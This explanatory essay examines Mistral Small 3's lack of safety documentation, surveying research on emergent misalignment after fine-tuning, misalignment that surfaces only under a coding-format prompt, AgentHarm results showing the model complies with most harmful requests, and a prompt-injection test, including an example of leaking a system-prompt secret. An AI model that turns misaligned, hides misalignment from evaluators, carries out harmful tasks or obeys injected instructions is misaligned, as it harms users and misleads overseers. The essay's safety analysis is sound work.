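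Schreiber and Goldstein report more reassuring results. They fine-tuned twelve open-weight models, none of them from Mistral, on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, around ten times as many as Mistral Small 3. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In one run, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task before it showed any misalignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

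Size alone does not seem to protect a model, though. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves mention another team's method that reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, one of them Mistral-Small-24B, whose name matches Mistral Small 3. That model must have shown some misalignment before the method reduced it.

The type of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues found that insecure code produced no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, averaged across the models. Other datasets did much more damage. The thirteen datasets included bad medical and legal advice, the two high-stakes fields that Mistral recommended for fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant versions they could find. A hospital would not knowingly train on anything like them, but it might train on thousands of old consultation notes without checking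 whether the advice in them was good. It is unclear how many bad notes it would take to cause misalignment.

### Whether later training repairs the damage

An obvious remedy is to retrain the model on good answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, fine-tuning them first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, the misalignment almost disappeared. When a system prompt told the retrained GPT-4o to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

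That remainder is small, and the repair clearly helped. Mixing the good and bad examples from the start worked less well. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code looked fine on the standard questions, so a developer who ran only that test would have declared it safe. With the coding prompt, however, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how long a repair lasts by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to fix the model, and the second round of risky advice did not undo the fix. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths were made similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the repaired model could be misaligned again. A developer can probably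 repair a damaged model, but it may take more than a handful of examples, and later fine-tuning can break the model again.

### What an open base offers and what it gives up

A company can fine-tune Mistral Small 3 on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. This matters to a hospital with patient records or a law firm with confidential files, and it is why Mistral advertised the model to organisations with sensitive data.

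Open weights also help safety researchers. Giordani could look inside the Qwen models to see what fine-tuning had changed. Schreiber and Goldstein could test early stopping on open models by saving copies of the model during training. They had no access to GPT-4o's intermediate versions, so they had to lower the learning rate instead, which makes each training step smaller.

A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can inspect the training data, test the result and shut down a model that proves dangerous. Mistral can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. These controls are far from perfect. Betley's team first found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, although OpenAI could at least have shut that model down.

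Mistral Small 3 probably made deliberate misuse only modestly easier, because anyone who wanted a model without refusals could already start from Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 32B, which were about as capable. Accidents seem a more distinctive risk, because Mistral was encouraging businesses to train their own expert models in medicine and law, and some of those businesses will have had no safety staff. They can reduce the risk cheaply by testing the model on questions unrelated to the training data, including some in the same format, before and after fine-tuning.

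## What the announcement and card say and omit about safety

Mistral published nothing in the announcement or on the model card about how often Mistral Small 3 helps with harmful requests or invents facts. A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes the model needs this kind of information about how it behaved beforehand.

### The two documents item by item

The table compares the announcement by Mistral AI with the instruct model's card, as Mistral AI worded it in February 2025.

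| | Announcement | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware needs | For a quantized copy | For quantized and full-size copies |
| Suggested system prompt | No | Yes |
| Privacy notice | No | Yes, about the personal data of people who download the model |
| Training data | Only that none of it was synthetic | No |
| Safety tests or refusal rates | No | No |
| Known limitations | No | No |
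| Forbidden uses or misuse risks | No | No |
| Safety advice for fine-tuning | No | No |

Mistral did not fill these gaps later. Its file list on Hugging Face shows that it last edited the card around the middle of 2025. In December 2026, the hosting company haimaker.ai still showed the card without a safety section, on a page that gives July 2025 as the model's last update.

The suggested system prompt is the only text in either document meant to make the model's answers safer. It tells the model to admit when it lacks information and not to "make up anything". It also tells the model to ask for details when a question is unclear, so a request for a good restaurant nearby should get the reply "Where are you?" These instructions may prevent some mistakes, but Mistral gave no figures for how well they work, and telling a model to admit uncertainty does not help when it is confidently wrong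 about, for example, a drug dose. The prompt is also optional, and some of Mistral's sample code on the card replaces it with one that requests direct answers followed by a drawing of a cat. The suggested prompt does not mention harmful requests.

The prompt also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 October 2023, which is the only clue to the age of the training data. Mistral did not say where the data came from or whether it had filtered out dangerous material.

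Mistral suggested two medical uses, diagnostics and triage, without any caveat. It called the second "customer triaging", which could mean anything from directing phone calls to deciding who sees a doctor first, where a mistake could be fatal. Neither the announcement nor the model card includes a medical test score or a recommendation that a clinician check the answers.

### Older cards and NVIDIA's page

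Mistral had once warned users about a model, but only after criticism. It released Mistral 7B in September 2023 without commenting on safety. The safety researcher Paul Röttger then compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model would give instructions for suicide and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Röttger mainly complained that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He argued that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start.

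Mistral then added a statement to its website and to Hugging Face that the instruct version had no moderation mechanism. Microsoft's *mistralai Mistral 7B Instruct v01*, a page in its model catalogue, reproduces the statement under the heading "Limitations". Developers could tell from this short statement that they would have to add their own filter.

A year later, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409*, which covers the 22-billion-parameter model of September 2024, contained no such warning and consisted almost entirely of sample code. That model had the research licence, so the change of licence does not explain the omission: Mistral had stopped warning users before it returned to Apache 2.0.

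NVIDIA, which offers Mistral Small 3 through its own service, includes a paragraph headed "Ethical Considerations" in *mistral-small-24b-instruct*. There it tells developers to make sure that the model suits their industry and to address "unforeseen product misuse", and it links to a form for reporting security flaws and other concerns. The paragraph would fit any model, and NVIDIA reports no safety tests either. It describes the collection of the training data as "Human, Unknown".

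Mistral took much the same approach to the card for a later model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* described that card as mostly about how to run the model.

### Safeguards on Mistral's own service

Mistral had safeguards in January 2025, but they covered its hosted service. Its usage policy bars customers from harmful uses. Mistral also offered a moderation model, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) dates to 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before Mistral Small 3. The model checks text that developers send it for several kinds of harmful content, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* lists as including hate, threats of violence and sexual material.

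The third safeguard was an option to have Mistral's server place a safety prompt before each conversation. In its paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral AI measured how much such a prompt reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The model scored 6.84 out of 10 on a chatbot test without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt, and 6.38 with the prompt Meta had written for Llama 2. Mistral's prompt therefore reduced quality only slightly, and Mistral could have printed something similar on the card.

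None of this binds someone who has downloaded the weights. The usage policy is part of Mistral's contract with its customers, and a downloader needs only the Apache licence, which has no rules against misuse. The moderation model is a separate program that a downloader need not run. The safety prompt is only text, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out.

Since Mistral AI retired Mistral Small 3 from its service in November 2025, anyone still using the model has had to run it themselves or rely on another host's rules. Mistral AI has since described a guard model with 3 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers and runs on one 16 GB graphics card. A business that knows it needs a filter could run one of that size alongside Mistral Small 3 on its own hardware.

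### Independent tests of version 2501

Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing numbers. Raj (2025) tested the instruct model on AgentHarm in May 2025 and reported the results in *AVID-2025-R0030*, an entry in the public AI Vulnerability Database. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues created AgentHarm in 2024 to test whether a model that can use tools will carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud or harassment. According to the leaderboard page *AgentHarm Benchmark*, each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, so researchers can also identify models that refuse too much.

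Mistral Small 3 refused 18.8% of the harmful requests. The harm score in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the harmful task the model completed.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 41.7% | 0.000 |
| Cybercrime | 35.0% | 0.000 |
| Harassment | 33.3% | 0.021 |
| Drugs | 15.0% | 0.160 |
| Hate | 10.0% | 0.013 |
| Fraud | 8.3% | 0.012 |
| Disinformation | 5.0% | 0.077 |
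| Copyright | 0.0% | 0.048 |
| All | 18.8% | 0.039 |

The refusal rates are consistent with the model refusing 33 of 176 requests, with 20 or 24 requests of each type. With so few of each, small differences between types mean little. But the model clearly complied with most of the harmful requests, and it refused only about two of the 24 involving fraud.

The harm scores may be low because the connection between the model and its tools failed during the test, which Raj ran through the hosting company Together AI. When the model did not refuse, it averaged only 0.046, so it seems to have been willing to do harm but bad at it. But it scored exactly zero on every cybercrime task it attempted, which should not happen with a model that is any good with tools, and Mistral advertised this one's "best-in-class agentic capabilities". Scores on the harmless counterparts would help settle this, but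 the entry has none. The refusal rates are probably more reliable, since a model can refuse without using any tools.

*AVID-2025-R0031* (Raj, 2025) tested the model on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The model answered 77.6% correctly, while guessing would give about 25%. The score measures the model's knowledge, not whether it would help someone planning an attack. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave its knowledge intact, so the result matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

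AVID (2025) reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input to override its developer's instructions. The model behaved harmfully in 29% of cases, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Mistral claimed on the card that the model has "strong adherence" to system prompts, and recommended it for customer service, where members of the public can type anything. If a shop put a secret discount code in the system prompt, an attacker might get the model to reveal it.

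Some tests covered only other versions of Mistral Small. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called Mistral-Small-Instruct, apparently the 22-billion-parameter predecessor, on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. It scored 68.8%, the average of the 20 models tested, while the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.5%. The questions came mainly from legal material in mainland China and Hong Kong, and they test knowledge of the law, which is a poor guide to whether a model would help someone break it.

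### The refusal figures for Mistral Large 4

By October 2026, Mistral AI had released the weights of Mistral Large 4 and reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company had measured among open models. The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in the JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm tests. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

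Mistral also addressed refusals of legitimate work. It reported that Large 4 helps with defensive security tasks "without unnecessary refusals" and scores 51% on an outside index of finding and patching software flaws. That score is a useful complement to the refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

Mistral Small 3 refused 35% of Raj's cybercrime requests, but this result comes from only one of the three tests, with a sample of about 20, so the gap between the two models may be smaller or larger than it looks. Mistral measured Large 4's refusals itself, and the announcement gives no comparable figure for biological weapons, fraud or harassment. Even so, anyone who fine-tunes Large 4 can now check whether it refuses fewer cyber requests. Two of the three tests already existed when Mistral released Mistral 7B's successors in 2024.

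### The pledge Mistral made in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The companies also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

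The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, eleven days after Mistral released Mistral Small 3. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework by then. Meta, which also released open weights, had published one a week before.

The commitments cover frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models available. Mistral Small 3 was not close to that level, so on a strict reading the commitments did not require Mistral to include anything in its card. The missing framework is harder to excuse, because Mistral had promised to publish one by a fixed date.

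### What the EU AI Act requires

The omission did not break EU law either. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market, including Mistral Small 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 of the Act gives the developer of such a model four main duties:

1. keep technical documentation for regulators;
2. give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
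3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Mistral Research License does not qualify because it bans commercial use, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explicitly exclude research-only licences. Apache 2.0 allows all four, and Mistral published the weights, a configuration file that sets out the architecture, and instructions for use.

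Returning to Apache 2.0 therefore probably frees Mistral from the duty to explain this model's limitations to the businesses that build on it. Those businesses may have duties of their own. For example, the Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, so a company that builds a triage system with the model will have to document its risks with little help from the card. Mistral must still publish a copyright policy and a summary of the training content by August 2027.

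The exemption would not apply if Mistral Small 3 posed systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Neither document gives *D*, but the formula also shows how many tokens it would take to reach the threshold. With 23.6 billion parameters, each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so Mistral would have needed about 71 trillion tokens. Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3, and at that number Mistral Small 3 would have used about a fifth of the threshold. It is very unlikely to have reached it.

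### Whether a small open model needs safety tests

In Mistral's defence, the model probably added little risk beyond that of comparable open models. Mistral has also long argued that openness makes AI safer. In a 2023 statement quoted by 404 Media, the company wrote that open models would let public institutions and companies "audit generative systems for flaws". Raj's tests are an example of this. Apache 2.0 allowed Together AI to host the model, so Raj could test it there without asking Mistral.

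But Raj reported the results almost four months after the release, when any flaw they revealed was already in copies that Mistral could not recall. A fix to open weights reaches only people who download the new version, so testing before release matters more than it does for a hosted model.

Users also need the original model's refusal rate as a baseline. Suppose the accounting-software firm from the earlier example fine-tunes the model on its support tickets and then finds that the tuned model refuses 10% of harmful requests. If the original refused 19%, the fine-tuning roughly halved the refusals, and the firm should look for the cause in its data. If the original also refused 10%, the fine-tuning probably did no harm in this respect. The firm could test the original itself, but many small businesses will not think to do so. Raj ran AgentHarm with free software, so Mistral could easily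 have run it once and put the result on the card.
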